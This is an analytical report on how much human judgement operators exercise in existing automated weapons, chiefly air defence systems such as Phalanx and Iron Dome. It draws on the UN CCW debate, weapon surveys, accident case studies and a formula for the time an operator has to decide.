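# What existing weapon systems show about human judgement in targeting

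## The question and the terms used to discuss it

An air defence system uses radar to find incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft, and a computer to track and aim at them. Many of these systems can run in two modes, which can use the same radar, missiles and crew. In one, the system fires only after an operator approves the launch. In the other, once someone has switched that mode on, the system fires by itself at anything that meets its programmed conditions, while an operator watches and can call off the attack.

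Such weapons are old and common. Engineers in the United States built the first automatic air defence system during the Second World War, and software that recognises a target from a stored signature has existed since the 1970s. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems. On longer-range systems such as the American Patriot, the choice of mode depends on the threat and the circumstances.

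A system's mode roughly determines whether a person or the machine triggers a launch, but it doesn't show how much human judgement went into the decision. An operator who must approve every launch, with a few seconds and a crowded screen, may contribute almost nothing except a delay. A commander who has limited an automatic system to a narrow sector of sky, knows what it will shoot at and knows that no friendly aircraft is due there has made a considered decision before the system fires.

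Human-machine interaction means everything that people and a weapon system do together, from setting up the system to stopping an attack. It helps to distinguish the extent of this interaction from its quality. *Extent* is how many steps of a targeting decision a person takes part in, and how often. *Quality* is how well that person understands the system and the situation and can change the outcome.

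### Guiding principle (c)

The pairing of quality and extent comes from a text that states adopted in November 2019. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1980, restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts that any party may join. The group drew up ten possible guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, listed as principle (c), a year later. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin connect the addition with states' growing attention to human control.

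Under principle (c), human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. This interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. When states determine "the quality and extent of human-machine interaction", they should consider "a range of factors", including the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the whole weapon system.

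Principle (c) gives no weights to the factors it covers. The crew of a gun defending a ship in empty ocean has less time than the crew of a missile battery under an airline route, but fewer ways to be wrong. A planner can learn from the principle that both differences matter, but not how much extra time would make up for the presence of airliners, or whether any amount would.

In its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy, called the principle a useful addition but only a "placeholder" for more substantial work. It also pointed out that "operational context" could mean one particular operation or something as broad as use at sea. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, took up the complaint the following spring. In its *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional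 Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020), it asked states to identify the factors that determine the necessary amount and quality of human control.

The United States gave a more practical answer in its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), which proposes that developers test weapons until they perform as anticipated, that armed forces train and certify operators, and that designers make the controls clear. Nearly all of these measures concern the quality of the weapons, training and controls, and they leave open which steps a person should take part in.

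### The steps of a targeting decision

To measure extent, one has to divide the decision up. A workable division has six steps: detect, identify, prioritise, authorise, engage and abort.

Boulanin and Verbruggen describe how air defence systems detect and identify threats. Radar detects an object from reflected signals, and a computer then judges whether it is a threat, usually by path and speed alone. The Phalanx, an American gun that protects ships at close range, checks whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed falls within a band that the crew can adjust. Longer-range missile systems often add identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that queries an aircraft's transponder. IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply does not prove that it is hostile.

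If several threats arrive together, the computer ranks them. A close-in gun generally fires at the most imminent one first. Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, estimates where each rocket will land and may recommend letting one fall if it threatens nothing of value.

Authorising is giving permission to use force, engaging is applying it, and aborting is stopping an attack that has already begun. People can have a larger or better role in any of the six.

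| Step | More extent | Better quality |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A person watches the sensor picture as well as the computer's alerts | The person knows what the sensor tends to miss, and in what weather or clutter |
| Identify | A person classifies each object or confirms the computer's label | The person knows what produced the label and has a second source to check it against |
| Prioritise | A person sets or changes the order of targets | The person can see why one target ranks first and what waiting would cost |
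| Authorise | A person approves each attack, where otherwise one approval would cover a whole class of targets | The person has the time and information to refuse |
| Engage | A person chooses the weapon and the moment of firing | The person knows how the weapon will behave after launch and what else is near the target |
| Abort | A person can stop the attack after launch as well as before it | The person notices that circumstances have changed, and the command to stop takes effect in time |

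The extent of human involvement in authorising a strike can be as high as possible while the quality of judgement is close to nil. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the expert group, describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but presses the approval button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. The paper argues that this operator exercises "little, if any, judgment".

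They also made the opposite argument, that automating basic tasks could give operators more time to understand the wider situation, and so improve the quality of human judgement while reducing its extent. This is plausible, but it depends on how crews use that time, which we can learn only from their actual experience.

States have disagreed most about aborting an attack. The same American paper gives a good reason for being able to do so. If the parties to a war agree a ceasefire after an operator has approved a target, nobody may still intend the attack on it. According to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), several delegations thought that human control depended on being able to intervene after activation. Others replied that every weapon has a point after which nobody can intervene, and some noted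 that many existing weapons cannot be supervised in real time.

A count of the human decisions behind an attack has to include those made when setting up the weapon. Loitering weapons, for example, fly over an area until they find something to attack, and some can then attack without further approval. People set the area, the flying time and the category of target before launch. Counting only from detection would leave out almost all the human decisions that shaped such an attack.

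### In the loop, on the loop

Most discussion reduces all of this to a few labels. A *semi-autonomous* weapon, once activated, engages only targets that a person has selected. An example is a missile that homes in on the ship its operator chose. A person is *in the loop* if the system fires only if that person authorises the engagement, and *on the loop* if the system fires unless that person stops it. In *automatic mode*, a system engages whatever meets its programmed conditions, with people on the loop. Diplomats also speak of *critical functions*, which are selecting a target and applying force to it.

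These labels describe a weapon's individual settings or functions better than they describe the whole weapon. The operator of the air defence system at the start of this section is in the loop until someone turns a switch, and on the loop afterwards. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that calling a whole system autonomous is imprecise, because the human role differs between functions and can change during a mission. States took a similar view in 2019, when they agreed that autonomy is a spectrum and that it is hard to draw a clear line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

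"In the loop" and "on the loop" also cover only two of the six steps, authorising and aborting. An operator in the loop may be approving a target that the computer found, labelled and put at the top of the list. If the label is wrong, whether the operator catches the error depends on what means they have of checking it.

A second pair of terms describes competing standards for what the human role should be. Under *appropriate human judgement*, the standard in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the required human role varies with the weapon and the context, and less involvement can sometimes be better. *Meaningful human control*, which many states and campaigners favour, requires substantive human involvement in every context, so merely switching a weapon on would never be enough.

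Principle (c) uses the neutral phrase "human-machine interaction" because of the disagreement over these words. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the American delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's 2019 report.

Each side has a fair objection to the other's term. The Americans object that an operator who only presses a button has control without judgement. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who prepared the Campaign's treaty proposal, objects that judgement concerns thought and leaves out the power to act on it. In the question-and-answer companion to *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty (2020) argues that people with control can both reason about an attack and make the machine follow their reasoning. A measure of quality therefore has to include both understanding and the ability to change the outcome,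 since a person can have either one without the other.

### Proposals to study existing weapons

Parties that disagree about the standard have each proposed looking at weapons already in service. The US Department of Defense did so first, through a working group that reviewed its past use of autonomy in weapons, including lessons learned, and possible future uses before the department issued its directive in 2012. The United States has concluded from studies of accidents, including Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft, that operator error often causes failures and that better training and adherence to procedure could prevent them.

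The term "operator error" can cover mistakes with different causes. Boulanin and Verbruggen warn that human supervision may itself cause problems if the crew lacks proper training, or if the display is too complex for even a trained operator to handle in an emergency. Investigators who look no further than the operator's mistake will miss the problem with the display.

In 2020 the United States suggested that the expert group clarify the law by considering how armed forces have used autonomous functions, which it noted they have done for decades. It did not want this work to lead to a binding code. In 2018 it had argued that technology changes so fast that any fixed standard would be obsolete soon after states agreed on it, and that states should exchange practices and review new weapons carefully.

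SIPRI wanted to move the stalled diplomatic debate forward. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought that states had become stuck arguing about which weapons count as autonomous, and that the focus on "full" autonomy did not match what armed forces were planning. They conducted their survey to provide concrete examples and to look for the parameters of meaningful human control in how existing weapons "are used or misused". When SIPRI launched the survey in November 2017, it quoted Boulanin's version of the core question, which was how autonomy changes the way people decide and act in war, and what would keep their control adequate.

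The survey recommends case studies and identifies loitering weapons as a good candidate because they are offensive and already in use. Such a study would vary the complexity of the area, the time the weapon spends searching, and the operator's role during the search.

*Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, sorts the components of meaningful human control into three groups. The decision-making components are that the operator understands the surroundings and the system and has enough time to deliberate. The technological components include reliability and the ability to intervene after activation. The operational components are limits on where, when and against what the weapon may act. The Campaign held that no component is sufficient alone, and that further analysis of existing and emerging technology could help decide which ones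 a treaty should require. States were still discussing a treaty in 2026.

Docherty tentatively concludes that Iron Dome and the Phalanx stay within meaningful human control, because they work within tight parameters in relatively controlled environments, target munitions and not people, and allow a human override. This is a reasonable reading of the design, but parts of it need checking. The Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats, which may have people aboard, and an override makes little difference if the engagement ends before anyone can use it.

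Russia opposed this approach, arguing in 2018 that the group should discuss future weapons with advanced artificial intelligence and leave aside existing highly automated systems. The objection has some merit, because most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves are defensive and recognise a few kinds of object by simple rules. Their record therefore cannot show how software that has learned to recognise targets will fail. It is probably more useful for understanding the operators, since short warning times, confusing displays and inadequate training do not depend much on how the software works.

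Secrecy is the more immediate obstacle. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that air defence systems seem to operate under different rules of engagement, which are the orders that set when and against what a crew may use force. They had too little information to compare these rules in detail.

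## Choosing which weapons to study and recording how people use them

A researcher studying existing weapons can start from one of several lists of partly automated weapons. The lists count different things, so a finding can depend on which list the researcher used.

### The main surveys

Boulanin and Verbruggen built the largest list for their 2017 SIPRI survey. It contains 381 military systems, 56 of them for air defence, and concentrates on twelve large arms-producing countries. Only 175 are definitely armed, and about a third of the 381 were still in development. The list includes unarmed systems because armed forces might arm them later. It leaves out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, which would have needed a separate study.

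The dataset has 154 systems with some automation in targeting. In 50 of them, the software only advises an operator, who decides whether to attack. Another 49 can attack without an operator's direct involvement, and 24 are surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish whether the remaining 31, a fifth of the total and mostly air defence systems, can fire by themselves.

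*The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) describes how Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, coded a narrower group of weapons in more detail. She recorded whether each of 284 weapons already deployed by the five largest arms exporters (the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany) had particular capabilities, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing. There were 18 capabilities by one count and "about 20" by Roff's own. She then combined the results into three indices: one for moving without help, one for identifying targets, and one for setting goals, planning and communicating. Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, but few had any of the abilities in the third.

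Roff coded every weapon in the same way, so she could compare older weapons with newer ones. But a yes for "target identification" doesn't show how well the weapon identifies targets, or whether any crew relies on it to do so. Other researchers can't easily check her coding, because the dataset is no longer on the university's website.

To study systems in depth, Bode and Watts (2021) limited *Meaning-less Human Control* to 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated. Their entries, published separately as *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode 2021), are mostly descriptive and cover each system's history, users, range, targets, upgrades, automatic functions, response time and the number of targets it can follow at once.

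The entry on the Crotale, a French short-range missile system, shows the advantage of this approach. A later version added an infrared camera. According to Thales, the manufacturer, radar shows an operator only that something is there, while the camera shows whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. The camera could improve the operator's judgement considerably, but a yes-or-no code for target identification would probably not capture the improvement.

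All three surveys mainly describe what a weapon can do and contain much less about what its crew does. Bode and Watts use response time and tracking capacity as stand-ins for human control, partly because those figures were available. They credit Maya Brehm, who read a draft, with pointing out two other factors that matter but have no heading in their catalogue: how long a system stays in automatic mode, and how many targets it can engage before a person has to act again.

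The surveys' totals are also hard to compare. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found at least 30 states that had or were developing defensive weapons with a mode in which people only supervise. Two years later, SIPRI counted 89 states with automatic air defences. Few states can have bought their first such system in those two years. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, since SIPRI's map also covers "semi-automatic" systems.

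Watts and Bode extended their work in 2023 with *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, which covers 24 loitering weapons. More recent publications have had other aims. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, announced a field manual for April 2026 that sets out scenarios in which armed forces could use autonomous weapons, with legal questions for each. SIPRI published policy studies in 2025. Anyone who starts from the older catalogues therefore has to update each entry, since SIPRI's count, for example, stops at April 2017.

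### What each choice of case allows

Bode and Watts wanted to include every main type of air defence, so they chose eleven short-range systems, which protect a ship or base out to about 15 kilometres, eleven missile systems that defend a wider area, and six that intercept ballistic missiles. If operators have the same difficulty with all three types, it probably doesn't come from one technology. A difficulty confined to one type is harder to explain, because the types differ in range, targets and warning time all at once.

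They also spread the sample across the countries that lead in developing autonomous weapons, and added others such as India and Israel, so an analyst is less likely to mistake one country's engineering habits for a general pattern. But this reveals little about crews, because many of the weapons are used by countries that didn't make them. More than twenty states have bought the Phalanx, for example, and they may train their sailors differently. The spread is also uneven, with twelve American and Russian systems and only two Chinese ones.

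The systems date from the 1970s to the present, so an analyst can follow one weapon through its upgrades and see when a task passed from the crew to the computer. The reason is harder to establish, because missiles also became faster over those decades. Designers may have automated a task because crews could no longer keep up or simply because computers had improved.

Bode and Watts chose to include two systems with a good reputation, the Phalanx and Iron Dome, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had described as apparently within meaningful human control. These systems are useful for testing the claim that automation weakens human judgement, because nobody could blame a notoriously bad design for a problem found in them. Concluding that a weapon is sound because it has no known problems would be riskier, since good crews, easy conditions or luck may explain why it has had no known accident.

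Bode and Watts also chose systems that had shot down airliners: the American Aegis in 1988, the Russian-made Buk in 2014 and the Russian-made Tor-M1 in 2020. Accidents attract investigators and journalists, so much more is public about what these operators saw and did than about an ordinary engagement. Such cases can show how a failure happened but not how often failures happen, and studying only failures can also bias the findings. Their study is still open to that bias because its detailed analysis of operators covers Aegis, Buk, Tor and the Patriot, which were all involved in shootdowns, and doesn't examine the crews of the Phalanx or Iron Dome in the same way.

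Their sample also leans towards weapons whose makers or owners discuss them publicly. For example, they dropped Russia's A-135 missile defence because almost nothing about its automation was public. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2021), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, presents ten weapons that differ in capability, scale, environment and country of origin. This selection shows the range of existing weapons well, but it can't show what is typical.

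### Why the weapon type is too broad a unit

The surveys have one entry per weapon type, perhaps with notes on its variants. This is too coarse for a study of human judgement, because people can have very different roles in using the same weapon.

Scharre and Horowitz give the early example of the German navy's Wren torpedo from the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. Captains found a ship before firing, because firing into apparently empty sea and letting the torpedo look for a ship would have wasted it. The mechanism would have been the same if they had fired without finding a ship first, but the torpedo would then have picked the target instead of the captain. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that researchers have to examine doctrine and procedures as well as technical specifications.

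How people use a weapon also depends on its mission. The Centurion, the land-based version of the Phalanx, engages only incoming projectiles, unlike the Phalanx at sea. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. On Aegis ships, commanders reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. An entry recording only that Aegis can fire automatically would misdescribe most of what those crews do.

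A better unit of study is one weapon in one mode, on one kind of mission, with one crew and one set of orders. A Patriot battery that stays in place still becomes a new case if its crew switches from approving each launch to supervising automatic launches, if new rules of engagement arrive mid-deployment, or if a less experienced crew takes over.

This approach multiplies the number of cases and leaves less information about each one. Nobody could fill in such records for all 381 systems in the SIPRI dataset, but a researcher can use the broad surveys to see which weapons exist and how common they are, then choose a few for close study. Ten detailed records that state what is missing would reveal more about operators than several hundred entries on hardware.

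Others think even a whole weapon is too narrow a subject. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) for treating the entire kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This argument has some merit for air defence, where a crew may depend on other units' radars. A record can account for this by noting where each piece of target information came from, while still focusing on the particular people who had to act on it.

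Each record also needs a date, because "in line with US policy" could soon mean something different from one year to the next. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

### A record sheet, with Iron Dome as an example

The top of the sheet should identify the case by weapon and software version, mode, mission, unit, orders in force and date. Six questions then cover the human role.

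1. **Who sets the parameters?** The answer should include when they did so and who can change the settings later. In automatic mode, much of the human judgement about what counts as a target goes into these settings.
2. **What does the operator see?** A label such as "hostile" is less useful than a label with the reasons for it, or with a second source to check it against.
3. **Which steps need consent?** The six steps from detection to abort provide the list. It is also worth noting whether one act of consent covers one target or many.
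4. **What can be aborted, and until when?** Scharre and Horowitz point out that a supervisor may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement but still able to shut the system down before the next one. "The operator can abort" might mean either, or that the crew can destroy a missile already in flight.
5. **How long does the system run unattended?** This should be recorded both in minutes and in the number of engagements possible before a person has to act.
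6. **Who trained the crew?** The manufacturer, the crew's own service and a foreign ally might each teach different things. The answer should say whether training included ambiguous targets and known faults.

Iron Dome is a good test because it is famous and people often cite it as an acceptable use of automation. The sheet below draws on Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey. It separates what they report about Iron Dome from their general statements about air defence systems, which may not hold for every system.

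| Question | Reported for Iron Dome | Reported for air defence generally | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the parameters? | The criteria for intercepting a rocket vary with the operational situation | Crews receive the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which define zones where it is safe to fire | Who decides which places to defend, and who can change this during an attack |
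| What does the operator see? | The system may recommend letting a rocket fall | Not stated | Whether the display shows the predicted landing point, its margin of error and nearby aircraft |
| Which steps need consent? | The choice of mode depends on the threat and the circumstances | A commander activates the system; an operator then approves launches in one mode and supervises in the other | Which mode is normal, who may switch, and whether one approval covers several rockets |
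| What can be aborted, and until when? | Not stated | The supervisor can always abort | The last moment at which this works, and whether it covers an interceptor in flight |
| How long does it run unattended? | Not stated | A commander keeps oversight throughout | Time in automatic mode, and engagements between human actions |
| Who trained the crew? | Not stated | Not stated | Everything |

A blank means that the survey does not give the answer, but the answer isn't necessarily secret. Israeli military publications, the manufacturer's manuals or interviews with former operators might fill some of the gaps.

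The sheet shows some of the extent of human involvement: someone decides to switch the system on, someone supervises it, and in one of the two modes an operator also approves launches. It contains almost nothing about the quality of that involvement, because it has the least information about the display and the training. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots based its tentative judgement of Iron Dome partly on the system's tight parameters and the possibility of a human override. The Campaign may be right, but the sheet can't confirm its judgement because it doesn't specify who controls the parameters or how late an override can come and still work.

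The first row may be the most important. Iron Dome doesn't try to stop every rocket, so not firing can be a mistake. If the map of defended places leaves out a building where people are sheltering, the computer may follow its instructions correctly and recommend letting a rocket hit it. An operator with seconds to decide is unlikely to notice the omission. Whoever drew the map had already made the decision that mattered, and the surveys contain no information about that person.

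### Problems with open sources

Rules of engagement cause the most difficulty because they determine how crews may use a weapon's capabilities, yet armed forces rarely publish them and they change with the conflict. Bode and Watts warn that a system may have automatic functions that its users never switch on. A catalogue entry is therefore best read as a record of the most a machine could do, which may be more than crews let it do.

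Scharre and Horowitz found different descriptions of the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that has since gone out of service. Some sources described it as able to fire by itself under supervision, and others as needing a person to authorise each shot. Both accounts could be accurate if the gun had an automatic mode that its operators were ordered not to use. A researcher who had to pick one account could not record this possibility, so capability and use need separate entries.

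Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate. A 2018 House of Lords report, cited by Bode and Watts, quotes the complaint that arms companies play up their products' autonomy in marketing and play it down before bodies such as the United Nations. Technical figures can also make a weapon look better than it is. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist, told Bode and Watts that manufacturers measure maximum range against large, unagile aircraft such as tankers. Against a low-flying target that manoeuvres, the real range is likely to be much shorter, so the crew would have less time than the advertised range suggests. The word "autonomous" can mislead too, since in air defence it sometimes means only that a battery can work without the rest of the network.

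Governments tend to err in the other direction. British doctrine has defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon in service comes close to meeting that definition, so the government can deny having autonomous weapons whatever its ships' guns do by themselves. In 2014 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that a human authorises every release of weapons in British operations, including by the Phalanx. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that guns of this kind normally run in automatic mode. Perhaps British crews restrict that mode more, or perhaps the minister counted switching it on as authorisation. The answer to the third question on the record sheet, how many targets one act of consent covers, would settle this.

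Test results are another gap, because ministries and manufacturers are unlikely to publicise failures. A weapon's public record can therefore make it look more reliable than it is. Combat sometimes reveals the weaknesses. Press reports from Libya, for example, described Russian-made Pantsir-S1 systems struggling to intercept small drones and being destroyed. But without the test results, an outsider can't know whether a weakness surprised the crew or whether they had been warned about it in training, and these would be very different failures.

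Collecting more sources helps only if they are independent. Boulanin and Verbruggen tried to find at least three for every system, often without success, and gave each entry a colour to show its reliability. The loitering munitions catalogue marks its gaps "No Data Available" and invites corrections. Both are good practice, but three news articles may all repeat one press release. Bode and Watts also used SIPRI's work as a source, so where they agree with SIPRI, they don't necessarily confirm its findings.

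Researchers should therefore trace each claim to its original source. The best-known claim on the Iron Dome sheet is that the system may recommend letting a rocket fall. Boulanin and Verbruggen took it from a product page by Raytheon, an American company that markets Iron Dome. The claim is probably true, but a researcher should still record it as the seller's description until a crew member or an official investigation confirms it.

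## Measuring the time an operator has to decide

In October 1967 two Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with three anti-ship missiles. According to the naval reference site NavWeaps, fleets had until then designed their air defences against piloted aircraft and had little that could stop a small missile flying low over the water. One response was the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy put on a ship as a prototype in 1973 and first installed in its production version in 1980. The Dutch navy tested a prototype of a similar gun, the Goalkeeper, in 1979. Watts and Bode quote its manufacturer, Thales, as saying that the Goalkeeper automatically performs the whole process from surveillance to destruction, including choosing the next target.

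Designers automated these guns because missiles left so little time to decide, and have given operators more to do against slower targets. Since 1999, a version of Phalanx has had control stations where operators can identify a helicopter or boat by sight before firing. A recent upgrade to Goalkeeper reportedly lets operators track and engage fast boats by hand. Both guns can still engage anti-ship missiles fully automatically.

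Vehicle protection systems leave an operator even less time. They are mounted on tanks and other armoured vehicles and shoot at incoming anti-tank rockets and missiles. Israel used one, Trophy, on its Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014. Boulanin and Verbruggen found 17 models, all designed to complete the whole sequence alone because nobody could authorise or even supervise a shot in time. They cite an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a missile fired from 10 metres. The vehicle's crew can switch the system off, but they can't judge an individual shot.

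### How Phalanx engages a target

Before Phalanx can do anything by itself, someone has to load it and put it in automatic mode. Its search radar picks up an approaching object at about 10 nautical miles, and the software starts to track and prioritise it. A second radar locks on at about 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles. The second radar follows both the bullets and the target, so the computer can correct the aim until they meet. The gun stops when the target breaks up or disappears from the radar, then moves on to the next threat. The system can process up to six threats at a time.

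A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 49 seconds to get from 10 nautical miles to 2. At 900 metres per second it takes about 16. A supervising operator may therefore have most of a minute to stop an engagement with the slower missile, if the radar detects it at 10 nautical miles.

The software tests an object's direction, path and speed to decide whether it is a threat, and sources differ on the path test. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the object's predicted path has to end at the ship. According to NavWeaps, which they cite, the object only has to be able to manoeuvre to hit the ship. A friendly aircraft that is going to pass close by might meet the second version of the test but not the first. Phalanx also doesn't recognise IFF replies, so a friendly aircraft's transponder won't protect it.

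### Accidents involving Phalanx

Things have gone wrong with Phalanx on standby, in automatic mode and under manual control. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. Bode and Watts note that the crew had watched the jet for an hour and that the captain had decided not to engage it. The crew had plenty of time to put the gun in automatic mode, but they didn't expect an attack.

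In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when an Iraqi missile approached a group of ships. The battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. *Jarrett*'s gun fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit *Missouri*, about three miles away, without injuring anyone. A British ship destroyed the missile. NavWeaps calls the incident a malfunction but doesn't explain it. None of the software's three tests checks what is behind a target. Stops keep the gun from firing into its own ship, but they don't protect other ships. In October 1989, fire from the Phalanx on USS *El Paso* killed an officer aboard another American ship during a gunnery exercise.

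On 4 June 1996 an American A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* in an exercise west of Hawaii. The ship's radar locked onto the aircraft, and its Phalanx gun shot it down. Both airmen ejected and survived. Japanese officials first suspected a mechanical fault. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported their view that the gun's programming should have prevented it from hitting the plane. A review board later found that the gun was under manual control, and that the gunnery officer had ordered it to fire while the aircraft was still within range.

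A person was therefore in the loop, the weather was clear, and the crew knew that a friendly aircraft was there. The time the officer could have waited depends on the length of the tow cable, which officials disagreed about. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the American figure for the cable as about 2.5 miles and the jet's speed as 340 knots, or 175 metres per second. At that speed, the target would have been about 23 seconds behind the aircraft. A Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long, which would have made the gap just over half a second.

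The American figure is more plausible. The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996) reported that aircraft typically tow such targets as much as three miles behind them. If that figure is right, the officer could have let the aircraft pass, but may have had no quick way to check which object the radar had locked onto. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras aimed along with the gun, which would have helped with that check.

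### Response time and number of targets

The table gives some of the response times and target numbers in Watts and Bode's catalogue. Response time is how long a system in automatic mode takes to engage a target after detecting it. Watts and Bode describe these reported figures as indicative.

| System | Reported response time | Reported number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper (Netherlands) | 5–6 seconds | Tracks 30, prioritises 4 |
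| Kashtan-M (Russia) | 3–6 seconds | Engages 6 |
| Pantsir-S1 (Russia) | 4–6 seconds | Tracks 20, engages 4 |
| MANTIS (Germany) | 4–5 seconds | No figure |
| Crotale NG (France) | 6 seconds | Tracks 8 |
| Rapier (UK) | 6 seconds | Engages 2 |
| Phalanx (US) | No figure | Processes 6 |
| S-400 (Russia) | 9–10 seconds | Engages 36 |

The S-400 defends a much larger area than the others, which are all short-range systems. Its response time is also the least certain, because the catalogue's source for it is a web page with a different system, the S-500, in its address.

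Some of these figures measure different things. The Goalkeeper's 30 is the number of targets it can follow on radar, and the S-400's 36 is the number it can shoot at, which is much harder, so the two aren't comparable. Rapier's six seconds is also ambiguous, because the catalogue doesn't specify whether the operator finds the target through a telescope and follows it with a joystick, or leaves the tracking to radar.

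Bode and Watts point out that many close-in systems respond in around six seconds, and they ask whether anyone could deliberate and abort an attack in that time. This is a reasonable worry about a system in automatic mode that fires as soon as it is ready, but Phalanx may not do so. The Virginian-Pilot reported that it could fire two seconds after detecting a target, but in the sequence above it does not fire until the target is about 2 miles away.

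When an operator has to approve the launch, a system with a short response time leaves the operator more time to decide. Response time alone therefore doesn't show how long the operator has.

### Calculating the time left for a person

A simple formula gives the time available for human judgement when a single threat flies straight towards the defended point at constant speed:

T = (Rd − Ri)/v − Ri/u − ts

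Here Rd is the distance at which the radar detects the threat, and Ri is the distance at which the interceptor has to hit it. The threat's speed is v, the interceptor's average speed is u, and ts is the system's reaction time. The first term is the time the threat takes to fly from the point of detection to the point of interception. The interceptor takes Ri/u to get there, and the system takes ts to prepare the shot. The remaining time is what a person has to decide.

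Suppose that the radar detects a threat at 20 km, the system needs 6 seconds, and the interceptor flies at 900 metres per second and has to hit the threat at 5 km. These values don't describe any particular weapon.

| | Threat at 300 m/s | Threat at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Threat's flight from 20 km to 5 km | 50.0 s | 16.7 s |
| Minus interceptor's flight | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Minus system's reaction time | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
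| Time left for a person | 38.4 s | 5.1 s |
| Time per threat, if four arrive together | 9.6 s | 1.3 s |

Tripling the threat's speed cuts the operator's time by much more than two thirds, because the interceptor and the computer still need the same 11.6 seconds. At about 1,300 metres per second, the operator has no time to decide. Above that speed, even a fully automatic system would be too late to hit the threat at 5 km.

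Late detection can shorten the operator's time to decide as much as speed can. If the slower missile flies so low that the radar first detects it at 10 km, the operator again has only about 5 seconds. *Requirements for the Command and Control of the UK's Ground-Based Air Defence*, from the British defence institute RUSI, observes that air threats have traditionally flown either low to avoid detection or fast at high altitude, and that this distinction is blurring. A missile that flies both low and fast would reduce the operator's time in both ways.

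A commander can gain time by letting the threat come closer. Intercepting the faster missile at 2 km would give the operator about 12 seconds but leave less room for a second attempt.

The last row of the table divides the available time by four. This assumes that one person considers the threats one after another while the computer prepares all four shots in parallel. If the computer also had to spend 6 seconds on each threat in turn, the operator would have about 5 seconds for each of the slower missiles, and the system couldn't deal with four of the faster ones at all. With 36 targets, even 38 seconds would allow about one second each, so a person could approve a plan for the whole group but couldn't consider each target.

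The formula is easy to use, but the values for real weapons and the operator's exact role are often secret. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a House of Lords inquiry, Watts suggests that governments could follow the example of the United States, which gave the UN expert group a presentation on C-RAM, the land-based version of Phalanx. The presentation described the system's automatic functions and what its operators do.

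### What the calculation leaves out

This formula measures time from when the radar detects an object, but the operator may not yet know what the object is. *Defensive Counter-Air Operations*, from JAPCC, a military research centre that works with NATO, treats identification as a separate step after detection and warns that the growing number of private drones makes identification harder in peacetime. If identification takes 30 seconds, an operator with 38 seconds has 8 left to decide what to do.

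More time helps only if the operator can use it to learn something. The *Stark*'s crew watched the Iraqi jet for an hour without realising that it would attack. The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had minutes to decide and still made a mistake. The formula can therefore rule out careful judgement when an operator has one second per target, but it can't confirm that an operator with a minute is weighing each decision.

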